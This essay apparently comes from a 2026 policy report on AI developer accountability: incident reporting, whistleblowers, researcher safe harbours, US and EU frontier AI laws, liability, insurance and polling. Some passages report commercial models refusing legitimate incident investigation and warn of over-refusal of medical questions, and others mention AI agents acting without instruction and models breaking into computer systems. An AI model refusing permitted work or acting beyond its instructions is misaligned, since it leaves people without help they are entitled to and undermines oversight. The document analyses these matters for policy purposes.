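The Super Intelligence Force's instruction is more like the FAA's first attempt than NASA's system, because the same body asks for reports and threatens those who fail. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, has technical staff who could understand the reports, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which ordered Fable 5 offline in June. Developers would probably speak more openly to an agency that had no such power over them.

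A company that is immune from fines should still have to tell its victims what happened. A confidential report might have helped other developers, but the Philadelphia police still needed to know that a tip was false.

### When the company says nothing

If managers decide not to report an incident, outsiders may depend on an employee to reveal it. For example, an engineer at Heron's developer might know that the company moved its danger threshold after the test. By speaking up, the engineer could lose their job, friends and, if the company pays partly in shares, a great deal of money.

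In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left over safety concerns, refused to sign and expected to give up about 85% of his family's wealth.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. He said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, some with Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' shares. The company dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises.

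Even if OpenAI never took anyone's shares, the threat could have kept people quiet. Outsiders also couldn't tell whether a former employee who said nothing had no complaints or had signed an agreement not to make any.

A month later, 13 current and former employees of leading developers published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the dangers that worried them weren't yet regulated. They asked companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, and for a promise not to punish employees who went public after other routes had failed.

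SB 53 meets some of these demands. It bars frontier developers from punishing or silencing covered employees who tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the Act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

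The law's protection has considerable gaps. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If Heron's engineer does that work, and the company hid the change to its threshold, the law would probably protect a report to the attorney general. It wouldn't protect a salesperson who saw the same email, or a contractor who ran the tests. It also doesn't protect someone who goes to a newspaper. Nor does it cover reports of reckless conduct that breaks no rule and falls short of the law's definition of catastrophe, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage.

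Other laws fill some of the gaps. California has a general law protecting employees who report lawbreaking. The EU's whistleblower directive now covers breaches of the AI Act, includes contractors and former staff, and protects public disclosure in some circumstances. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill that would cover current and former workers, including contractors, and stop companies from making them waive their rights.

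Companies have a fair reason to punish some leaks. An employee who posts the details of a safeguard to prove that it is weak could help criminals get around it. Protecting reports to a competent authority largely avoids this problem, as long as the authority acts on them. If it doesn't, a law that protects only those reports leaves the employee with no other protected way to raise the concern.

### Protecting outside researchers

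Outside researchers can also find a developer's failures, but testing a model for dangerous behaviour often breaks the terms of service. The company may close their accounts, and they may fear a lawsuit under American laws against hacking or bypassing digital locks. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main hacking law. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it is unclear how far "security research" covers testing whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice.

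*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes two protections for researchers who act in good faith and follow a developer's rules for disclosing flaws. With a legal safe harbour, the developer promises not to sue them. With a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend their accounts, or at least gives them an independent appeal. The second matters because researchers can't finish their work without an account, even if nobody sues them.

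Such a promise doesn't cover people who steal data or harm users. It also binds only the company that makes it, so a researcher whose test reached another company's systems could still be in trouble.

When the proposal appeared, many technology companies already offered legal protection for research into ordinary security flaws. OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its legal protection to research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety. Anthropic promises in its disclosure policy not to take legal action over good-faith security research. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published standard terms for AI research that developers can adopt. Some developers instead give selected researchers special access, but Longpre and colleagues object that this lets a company favour people who are unlikely to embarrass it.

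When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face had to use GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own computers. A technical safe harbour that included verified incident investigators would let victims use the best available tools to investigate attacks, including those carried out by the developer's own model.

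## Can law make neglecting safety cost more than it saves?

Incident reports, whistleblowers and outside researchers make it more likely that someone discovers a developer's neglect of safety. The law largely determines how much that discovery costs the developer. Regulators can fine the company or halt its product, and victims can sue it. Insurers can charge it more for poor safety or refuse to cover it, and government buyers can refuse to deal with it.

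In early December 2026 the United States had state laws on the severe risks of frontier models but no federal one. The European Union had a broader law with much larger fines.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53 was the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York rewrote its RAISE Act in March to follow California's closely. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. By August, the American advocacy group ARI (2026) counted three states with such laws. The EU's AI Act regulates many kinds of AI, but the table covers only its rules for general-purpose models.

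| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | The EU's AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU; extra duties for the most capable, normally those above 10²⁵ operations |
| **What they must publish** | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | Much the same; large developers also file a disclosure statement with the state | A summary of the training data; most safety documents go only to officials |
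| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Enforcer** | The state attorney general | The attorney general and the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
| **Status in December 2026** | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |

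The American fines are small partly because lawmakers cut them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York's original law allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that, across the states, the strictest bills failed, while those that passed were modest and matched what the industry already did.

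A law that mirrors existing practice can still stop companies from abandoning it. Under SB 53, a large developer can't drop or ignore its framework, but it can weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Vague frameworks also make the law hard to enforce. Fortune reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a programming model without safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. Only the attorney general can seek a fine under SB 53, and would have to show that OpenAI's reading was wrong.

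### When is a fine big enough?

Suppose a developer would lose $100 million in profit by delaying a release to finish its safety work. A $1 million fine would not deter it from skipping that work, even if the state were certain to catch the developer.

Now suppose the developer has a yearly turnover of $30 billion and sells in the EU, where the maximum fine would be $900 million. By the rule from the payoff table, that fine deters the developer if the chance of having to pay it is more than 100/900, or about 11%.

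However, regulators rarely impose the maximum. The EU's privacy law allows fines of up to 4% of turnover, but one of the largest, €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023, was only about 1% of its turnover for the previous year. In the example, a 1% fine would be $300 million, which would deter the developer only if the chance of paying it were above one in three. A 0.3% fine would be $90 million, which wouldn't deter the developer even if the fine were certain.

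The calculation also leaves out some costs that could matter more than the fine. A court might order the company to withdraw the model. Customers might leave, and losing 1% of them would cost this developer about $300 million a year in revenue. An official finding that the company broke its own safety rules could help anyone suing it. So a $1 million fine may do some good, but mostly through the publicity it brings.

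A developer may also escape a fine because its neglect was legal. SB 53 would punish the developer only if it had skipped work that it promised in its own safety framework.

### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a federal bill that would go further than the state laws. Its full name is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office sets out three tiers of developer, each with all the duties of the tiers below it.

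| Tier | Who belongs to it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly outside audit; register with the government |
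| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed verification organisation for continuous assessment |

The top tier contains roughly five companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post also notes that the bottom tier has no minimum revenue. An earlier draft set a minimum, which would have exempted a well-funded company that trained frontier models but had nothing to sell.

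The yearly audit checks whether a developer has followed its own framework. Under the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The payment may not depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. These rules would stop a developer from buying a particular finding, but it could still replace a strict auditor with a lenient one the following year.

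The rules for verification organisations are better. The Commerce Department would license them, and they would have to show they were independent of the AI industry. They would judge whether the developer's safeguards were good enough, which is harder than judging whether it had followed its own rules. At least every six months they would send a report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for changes first. If a model turned out to have inadequate safeguards, the organisation that had approved it would lose its licence, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This resembles the scheme of Bova and colleagues, in which auditors lose their pay for misconduct they should have caught.

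The bill's definition of "good enough" is less convincing. A model passes if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the likelihood and size of each. Read literally, this would allow a model that was expected to bring $20 billion of benefits and had a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage, because the expected damage is $10 billion. The people who benefit also might not be the ones in danger. Officials could write stricter minimum requirements for frameworks, but a company might challenge any that went beyond this test.

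Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and large developers would also have to send officials a quarterly summary of the risks from models they use internally. Fines could reach $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately. If the developer in the example kept its model on sale for 300 days without completing the required work, and a court treated this as one continuing violation, the fine could be $300 million. A one-in-three chance of paying it would cancel out the $100 million gain. State attorneys general could also sue, which would help if federal officials were reluctant to.

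### Who could stop a dangerous model?

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Violations would carry fines of up to $10 million a day, and deliberate ones would be crimes.

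The bill would limit federal officials' power by making this the only way they could restrict a frontier model on such grounds. In June the government took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline with a letter, and in August ARI complained that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". A developer has more reason to prepare for an order if it knows what would trigger one and how to get it lifted.

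In return, developers would get relief from state laws. States could no longer impose new duties on frontier developers on audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk, and the summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States would keep their general laws and their rules on how people use AI, protecting children and their own purchasing.

A single set of rules would be cheaper to follow, and the federal rules would include audits that SB 53 doesn't require. But if Congress set weak standards, or never updated them, states couldn't fill the gap. The bill's forerunner, the draft Great American AI Act, would have blocked state laws on AI development for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The research institute LawAI called that draft the best attempt yet at a federal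 framework, but opposed passing it without narrower limits on the states and somewhat stronger federal powers. The FRONTIER Act narrowed those limits, although Trahan's summary mentions no expiry date. An expiry date would be useful because it would make Congress reconsider the rules as the technology changed.

### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, describes how the company asked for less than the FRONTIER Act, though many safety advocates had expected it to ask for more.

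| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside evaluators** | The Commerce Department licenses them | They certify themselves |
| **Blocking a model** | The Secretary of Commerce issues an order, which the developer can challenge | The department must persuade a federal court |
| **Updating the rules** | The department sets minimum standards and revises them | The department can't set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe |
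| **State laws** | No new state duties on transparency, audits or incident reports | Similar, and state legislatures and courts also can't suspend a model because of catastrophic risk |

LawAI's Charlie Bullock expects self-certified evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Gujarat's pollution auditors did much the same, even though the state certified them.

The rules on blocking a model in Anthropic's draft bill caused the most anger. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the government could act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The FRONTIER Act uses a similar threshold. But under Anthropic's draft, the court would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators, and would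 have to consider how blocking the model would hurt the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode observed that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from not blocking it.

After the order against Fable 5, Anthropic had some reason to want a judge involved. But a trial may take too long when a danger is imminent. The FRONTIER Act's approach of acting first and holding a hearing soon afterwards seems a better compromise, because the 45-day limit also reduces the harm a mistaken order can do.

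Hashim acknowledges that the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some areas, including the security of AI companies and the risks of automated AI research. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft put the company's existing proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and didn't contain everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthropic seemed willing to accept a compromise that would be unacceptable even on good terms. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that by 20 October the company had promised to rewrite part of the draft.

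### Rival plans in Congress

A stricter bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would create a federal programme to test advanced AI systems, prohibit the release of any whose developer did not take part, and fine violators at least $1 million a day. In September they pressed for a vote and wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Three other senators, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, were negotiating a separate safety bill (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Thune leads the Senate's Republican majority, so his involvement could help a bill reach a vote.

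The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action by 9 September. House Speaker Mike Johnson then signalled that the House wouldn't act on AI before the November elections. President Trump called the danger of AI taking over the world a hoax.

Congress had passed none of these plans by early December. Its two-year term ends on 3 January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse and have to be reintroduced. Developers therefore don't yet risk the proposed fines by neglecting safety, although a company planning years ahead might expect something similar to pass eventually.

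### Using consumer law

Meanwhile, officials are applying older laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes consumers substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

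In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had sent legal demands for information to Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, October 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models (Axios, October 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

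The FTC usually can't fine a company for its first deceptive or unfair practice, but it can obtain an order governing the company's conduct and seek fines if the company violates it. Facebook accepted such an order on privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion for violating it in 2019. That was about 9% of its previous year's revenue, a far larger share than the AI Act allows. An FTC order against an AI developer might therefore matter mostly because of the potential fine for violating it.

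State attorneys general enforce similar laws. Eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida sued in June (*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Tech Policy Press, October 2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

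Fines under state consumer laws can add up quickly. California allows up to $2,500 for each violation of its unfair competition law. If a court counted each of a million misled users as a violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. Courts have wide discretion and seldom go that far, but the possibility gives a company reason to settle and accept new safeguards as part of the deal.

These laws mainly protect customers, so they are poorly suited to cases where a criminal uses a model to defraud someone else. Deception law can also encourage companies to say nothing about safety, because they can't be liable for false claims they never made. A law requiring them to publish a framework and test results would make that silence illegal, which is a good reason to have both kinds of law.

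### Negligence and strict liability

Victims can also sue for compensation. In most American cases they must prove negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused their harm. Under strict liability, the company must pay for harm it causes even if it was careful. In *Strict liability is gaining traction*, Kahn (2026) gives the example of tiger owners, who in many places must pay if their animal hurts someone. Support for holding AI developers strictly liable grew in October 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents did things nobody had told them to do.

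Suppose Heron has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and an extra safety test costing $5 million would cut that chance to 0.2%. The test lowers the expected harm from $10 million to $2 million, so it is worth more than it costs.

Under negligence, a court would probably expect the developer to run the test. If the developer skips it, it will owe $10 million on average. If it runs the test, it spends $5 million and owes nothing even if Heron causes harm. Under strict liability, skipping the test still costs $10 million on average, while running it costs $5 million for the test plus $2 million for the remaining expected harm, or $7 million in total. A developer that could pay the whole $1 billion would run the test under either rule.

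Under negligence the victims pay for the remaining $2 million of harm, whereas under strict liability the developer does. Strict liability therefore gives the developer reason to look for precautions that no court would think to require. It also gives the developer reason not to release Heron at all if the model would earn less than the combined cost of the test and the remaining harm.

Negligence law has another weakness in a new industry, because courts often judge reasonable care by what other companies do. If every developer skips a test, each can argue that skipping it is normal. Courts can reject that argument. In 1932 an American appeals court held a tugboat company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugboats had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, even though few tugboats carried them. But a victim would still need to know which test the developer skipped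 and show that running it would have helped, and the developer has most of that evidence.

The EU is moving partway towards strict liability. From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply new product liability rules that treat software, including AI, as a product. People injured by a defective product won't have to prove that the maker was careless. They will still have to prove that the product was defective, but courts can order companies to hand over evidence and can presume a defect when the technology makes proof too difficult. The rules cover only products that go on sale after that date, and only individuals can claim, so a company harmed by a hack couldn't.

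### When the developer can't pay

Both rules fail if the harm is larger than the developer can pay. If Heron's developer could pay at most $200 million, a 1% chance of $1 billion of harm would cost it an expected $2 million instead of $10 million. The test costs $5 million and would save it at most $2 million by cutting the chance to 0.2%, so a developer that cared only about money would skip the test.

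The largest developers could pay far more than $200 million, but a larger disaster would create the same problem for them. Smaller AI companies can run out of money sooner. Character.AI, a chatbot company that several families had sued over harm to their children, had filed for bankruptcy by mid-October 2026. Whatever the reason for a bankruptcy, people with claims against the company usually have to share what is left with its other creditors.

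One remedy is compulsory insurance. If the law required Heron's developer to carry $1 billion of cover, an insurer would expect to pay out $10 million a year without the test and $2 million with it. If the premium reflected this, running the $5 million test would cut the developer's premium by $8 million a year. The insurer would need to know whether the developer had run the test.

American nuclear operators have had to carry insurance since 1957. Each power plant must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors share the bill, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. This gives every operator a financial interest in the safety of the others, an interest AI developers mostly lack. The law also caps the industry's liability at that total, so victims or taxpayers would bear part of the cost of a worse accident.

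The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed another remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a model causes a small harm that could easily have been a disaster, the court would add punitive damages on top of compensation, to reflect a disaster too large for anyone to have paid for.

Suppose a fault causes 50 small accidents, each doing $1 million of harm, for every $1 billion disaster. The developer can pay at most $200 million, so $800 million of the disaster's harm would go uncompensated. If the court adds $16 million to the damages for each small accident, the additions total $800 million. The developer then pays for the risk before a disaster bankrupts it.

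This is an ingenious answer to the bankruptcy problem, but nobody knows how many small accidents the fault causes for each disaster. If it causes 500, the right addition is $1.6 million, and if it causes five, it is $160 million. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and here they would be 16 times. Congress or state legislatures could authorise larger payments, but the courts might still strike them down. Large damages for each near miss would also give developers another reason to keep near misses quiet, so this remedy needs strict reporting rules.

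### Objections to strict liability

Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but victims still have to prove that the model caused their harm. If a criminal breaks into a hospital's computers with help from several AI models and some public websites, it may be impossible to tell which one made the break-in possible. Developers could keep logs that would help, and a law could presume causation if the logs were missing.

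Kahn warns that strict liability could curtail the development of open models. Anyone can download and change an open-weight model, so its developer can't withdraw it, monitor its use or stop people from removing its safeguards. Few companies would release one if they had to pay for any harm users caused with it. That would partly serve the law's purpose, since a model that nobody can recall may be more dangerous. But open models also have benefits the developer isn't paid for. Hugging Face, for example, used one to investigate the attack on its systems. The new EU rules exempt free, open-source software that people develop or supply outside business, which protects volunteers but not a company that releases an open model to win customers.

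Misuse by customers raises a similar problem. If a travel agency gives a chatbot access to its customers' bank details and ignores the developer's instructions, making the developer pay for all the harm would give the agency too little reason to be careful, while making the agency pay for all of it would give the developer too little. Courts can divide responsibility between them, and the developer can also require the agency by contract to cover certain losses. Kahn expects that strict liability might also push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer that has to pay for a bank's mistakes may prefer to offer the banking service itself and control the safeguards.

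The broadest objection to strict liability is that developers would pay for all the harm their models caused but receive only part of the benefit, so they might hold back models that would help people on balance. This objection is serious for everyday uses such as medical advice, where a cautious developer might make its model refuse useful questions, but weaker for catastrophic risks. The law could reasonably keep negligence for ordinary mistakes and apply strict liability to a short list of severe harms, such as a model breaking into other people's computers without being told to.

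### What insurers would need to know

An insurer sets a premium by estimating how often it will have to pay and how much, then adding its own costs and profit. Car insurers can base these estimates on millions of past accidents, but an insurer of frontier AI developers would have only a few years of incidents from a handful of companies, whose products change every few months. It would therefore have to examine each developer's safeguards directly, which would require something like the level 2 audits that Brundage and colleagues recommend.

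Many claims could also arrive at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year and will almost never pay more than $20 million. If all 1,000 businesses use the same model and a single fault could hit them together, the expected payment is still $10 million, but the insurer now faces a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. It has to be able to find that $1 billion, so it will charge much more for the cover or refuse to sell it.

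There is good evidence that insurance can make companies safer when the premium reflects the risk. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) examined leaks from underground fuel tanks at petrol stations and similar sites. Many American states paid for the clean-up from a public fund that charged all owners about the same, but Michigan closed its fund and left owners to buy private insurance. Insurers charged more for old tanks and less for better-protected ones. Yin and colleagues estimated that the change reduced costly leaks by more than 20%.

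But insurers understood fuel tanks well. They could see a tank's age and construction, and they had records of thousands of past leaks. They would find it much easier to price the frequent, small mistakes of a customer service chatbot than the chance of a frontier model helping someone make a weapon.

Munich Re has insured companies against poor performance by AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling cover through the Lloyd's of London market for losses from faulty AI tools such as chatbots. The AI Underwriting Company combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and regular tests, so a business has to improve its safeguards to get cover.

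Other insurers have been withdrawing from AI risks. Since January 2026, standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policies for much of the American insurance industry, has let insurers exclude harm from generative AI from ordinary business liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a much broader exclusion for some of its policies. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one of its sources said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would pay for less than a third of a $1 billion disaster.

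An exclusion can give a developer's customers a reason to demand better evidence of safety, as when a bank learns that its insurer won't cover a chatbot's mistakes. Compulsory insurance could backfire, though, if the government set the price too low or lawmakers let insurers ignore differences in safety. Careless developers would then get cheap protection from lawsuits and have even less reason to change.

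### Governments as customers

A government can also make safety a condition of its contracts, often without passing a new law. It could require an outside audit and prompt incident reports, and reserve the right to cancel if the developer broke its own safety framework. The United States already does something similar for cloud computing. Under the FedRAMP programme, companies that want to store federal data generally have to pass a security assessment by an approved outside firm, and many also use the result to reassure private customers.

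The money at stake is moderate for the largest developers. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Suppose losing such a contract would cost a developer $50 million in profit. That is less than the $100 million gain from skipping its safety work, so the threat wouldn't be enough even if the developer were certain to be caught. A condition that applied to every government contract, or that large private buyers copied, would have more effect. It would work best on smaller developers for whom the government was a major customer.

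Government buyers may also want something other than safety. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model, it lost the contract, so procurement in that case penalised a company for keeping its own limit. An agency that depends on one developer's model may also hesitate to cancel its contract after a breach. Both problems are smaller if the conditions are public and the same for every supplier, and if someone outside the agency decides whether a developer has met them.

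States may find procurement especially useful if the FRONTIER Act passes, because the bill would not override their purchasing rules. California could no longer require every frontier developer to publish a safety framework, but it could still refuse to buy from those that didn't.

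## How far does the public trust AI developers?

Public distrust can put pressure on a developer because customers can take their business elsewhere and voters can elect politicians who promise stricter laws. In autumn 2026 most Americans distrusted the people who run AI companies, but they were using AI more than in the previous winter.

### The autumn polls

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,202 American adults from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. It found that 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% answered "not so much", 21% had some trust and 3% had a lot. In the same poll, 86% favoured requiring developers to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. The interviews followed the summer's break-ins by AI models and ended two days before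 the companies signed the Accord.

Americans also rated safety above keeping their country's lead in AI. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) notes that 69% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought it important to stay ahead of China, but that it was unclear how they ranked this against safety. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) reports on a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the same month in which respondents had to choose. In that poll, 73% put safe and responsible development first and 23% put keeping the American lead first. In the same poll, 73% worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm.

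How many people want AI to slow down depends on the question. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 77% chose slowing down or stopping until someone can evaluate the systems' safety. 30% chose stopping. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, similarly reports that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought the pace was too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said a slowdown would be good, 13% said it would be bad, and about a third were unsure or didn't answer.

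The parties differ more on how serious the risks are. In an Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

The 86% support for safety standards is impressive, but it doesn't show that people would accept much inconvenience to get them. Quinnipiac named slower development as the downside, but most Americans already think AI is moving too fast, so many of them would see a slowdown as a benefit. A stricter test would be to ask whether they would pay $5 more a month, or put up with a chatbot that refused more harmless medical questions. The figure also doesn't show whether respondents knew about existing rules such as California's SB 53. Some may have wanted stricter rules, while others may have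 thought there were none.

### Trust in whom, to do what?

In November YouGov asked Americans, "How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?" (*How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders*, 2026). The question omits O'Neill's "to do what?", so respondents may have had different tasks in mind.

Other pollsters ask about a specific task or about groups other than AI developers. In a Pew Research Center survey on whether various groups act in the public's interest, technology leaders came last (Ludwig, *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders*, 2026). Gallup asked about businesses that use AI, which include banks and shops as well as developers (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). The table adds American results from three international sources: Ipsos (2026), Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) and Pew Research Center's *How People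 Around the World View AI*.

| Whom Americans were judging | To do what | Share who trust them | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies | Not specified | 24% | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 |
| Technology leaders | Act in the public's best interests | 33% | Ludwig, November 2026 |
| Businesses | Use AI responsibly | 27% | Gallup, 2026 |
| Companies that use AI | Protect personal data | 34% | Ipsos, spring 2026 |
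| Their government | Regulate AI responsibly | 31% | Stanford HAI, 2026 report |
| Their country | Regulate AI effectively | 44% | Pew Research Center, 2025 |

The last two questions are nearly the same, but the answers differ by 13 points. "Government" may make people think of the administration in office, while "country" could include courts, states and experts. Even with the broader word, answers differed by party. In the Pew survey, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI.

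People who distrust developers don't necessarily trust politicians to control them. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% said neither party could be trusted to handle AI well. This distrust may be part of why "independent" standards appeal to people, though Quinnipiac didn't specify in its question who would write them.

Poll results also depend on which answers people can choose. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives, and 53% said more harm. Gallup asked about society and let people answer that the harm and good were equal. A majority (52%) chose that answer, while 39% said more harm.

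Polls about named executives need particular care. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) describes an August survey that asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted each of nine executives to act responsibly on AI. Microsoft's Satya Nadella was the most trusted, at 35%, while 69% said they didn't trust OpenAI's Sam Altman. But *Americans Are Divided on AI* (Navigator Research, 2026) reports that when the progressive polling group let adults of all ages say they didn't know an executive, 65% said so of Altman and 83% of Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Some of the young people who said they didn't trust Altman have therefore probably never heard of him.

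### Did opinion improve in October?

Navigator also found that AI itself had become more popular. In September, 42% of Americans viewed it favourably and 51% unfavourably. On 1–5 October, the figures were 46% and 45%. If each poll covered about 1,000 people, a figure could shift by around four points between them by chance. The rise in favourable views could be due to chance, but the six-point fall in unfavourable views probably isn't.

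Republicans moved more than the public as a whole, from an even split to 54% favourable and 39% unfavourable. Trump had just hosted the AI summit where the companies signed the Accord, and that may have reassured some of his supporters. However, 59% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the summit and the executive order he signed there. Republicans had also been about as favourable in December 2025, so the even split in September may have been a brief dip after several AI leaders called for a slowdown.

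The October improvement looks more like a short-term swing than a recovery, because longer comparisons show opinion getting worse. Pew surveyed 5,273 adults from 12 to 18 October, a week after Navigator finished. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that more people worried AI was moving too fast and that young adults were driving a rise in concern about its effects on education and the environment. In June, 52% of Americans told the Pew Research Center (2026) that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Gallup found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% in a year, and from 30% to 20% among people under 30.

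### High-trust and low-trust countries

Ipsos surveyed 23,532 adults in 32 countries in March and April 2026. The table shows how many in each country trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data, and how many said AI products made them excited or nervous.

| Country | Trust companies with data | Excited | Nervous |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 74% | 79% | 63% |
| China | 73% | 83% | 40% |
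| Italy | 61% | 47% | 45% |
| South Korea | 36% | 74% | 40% |
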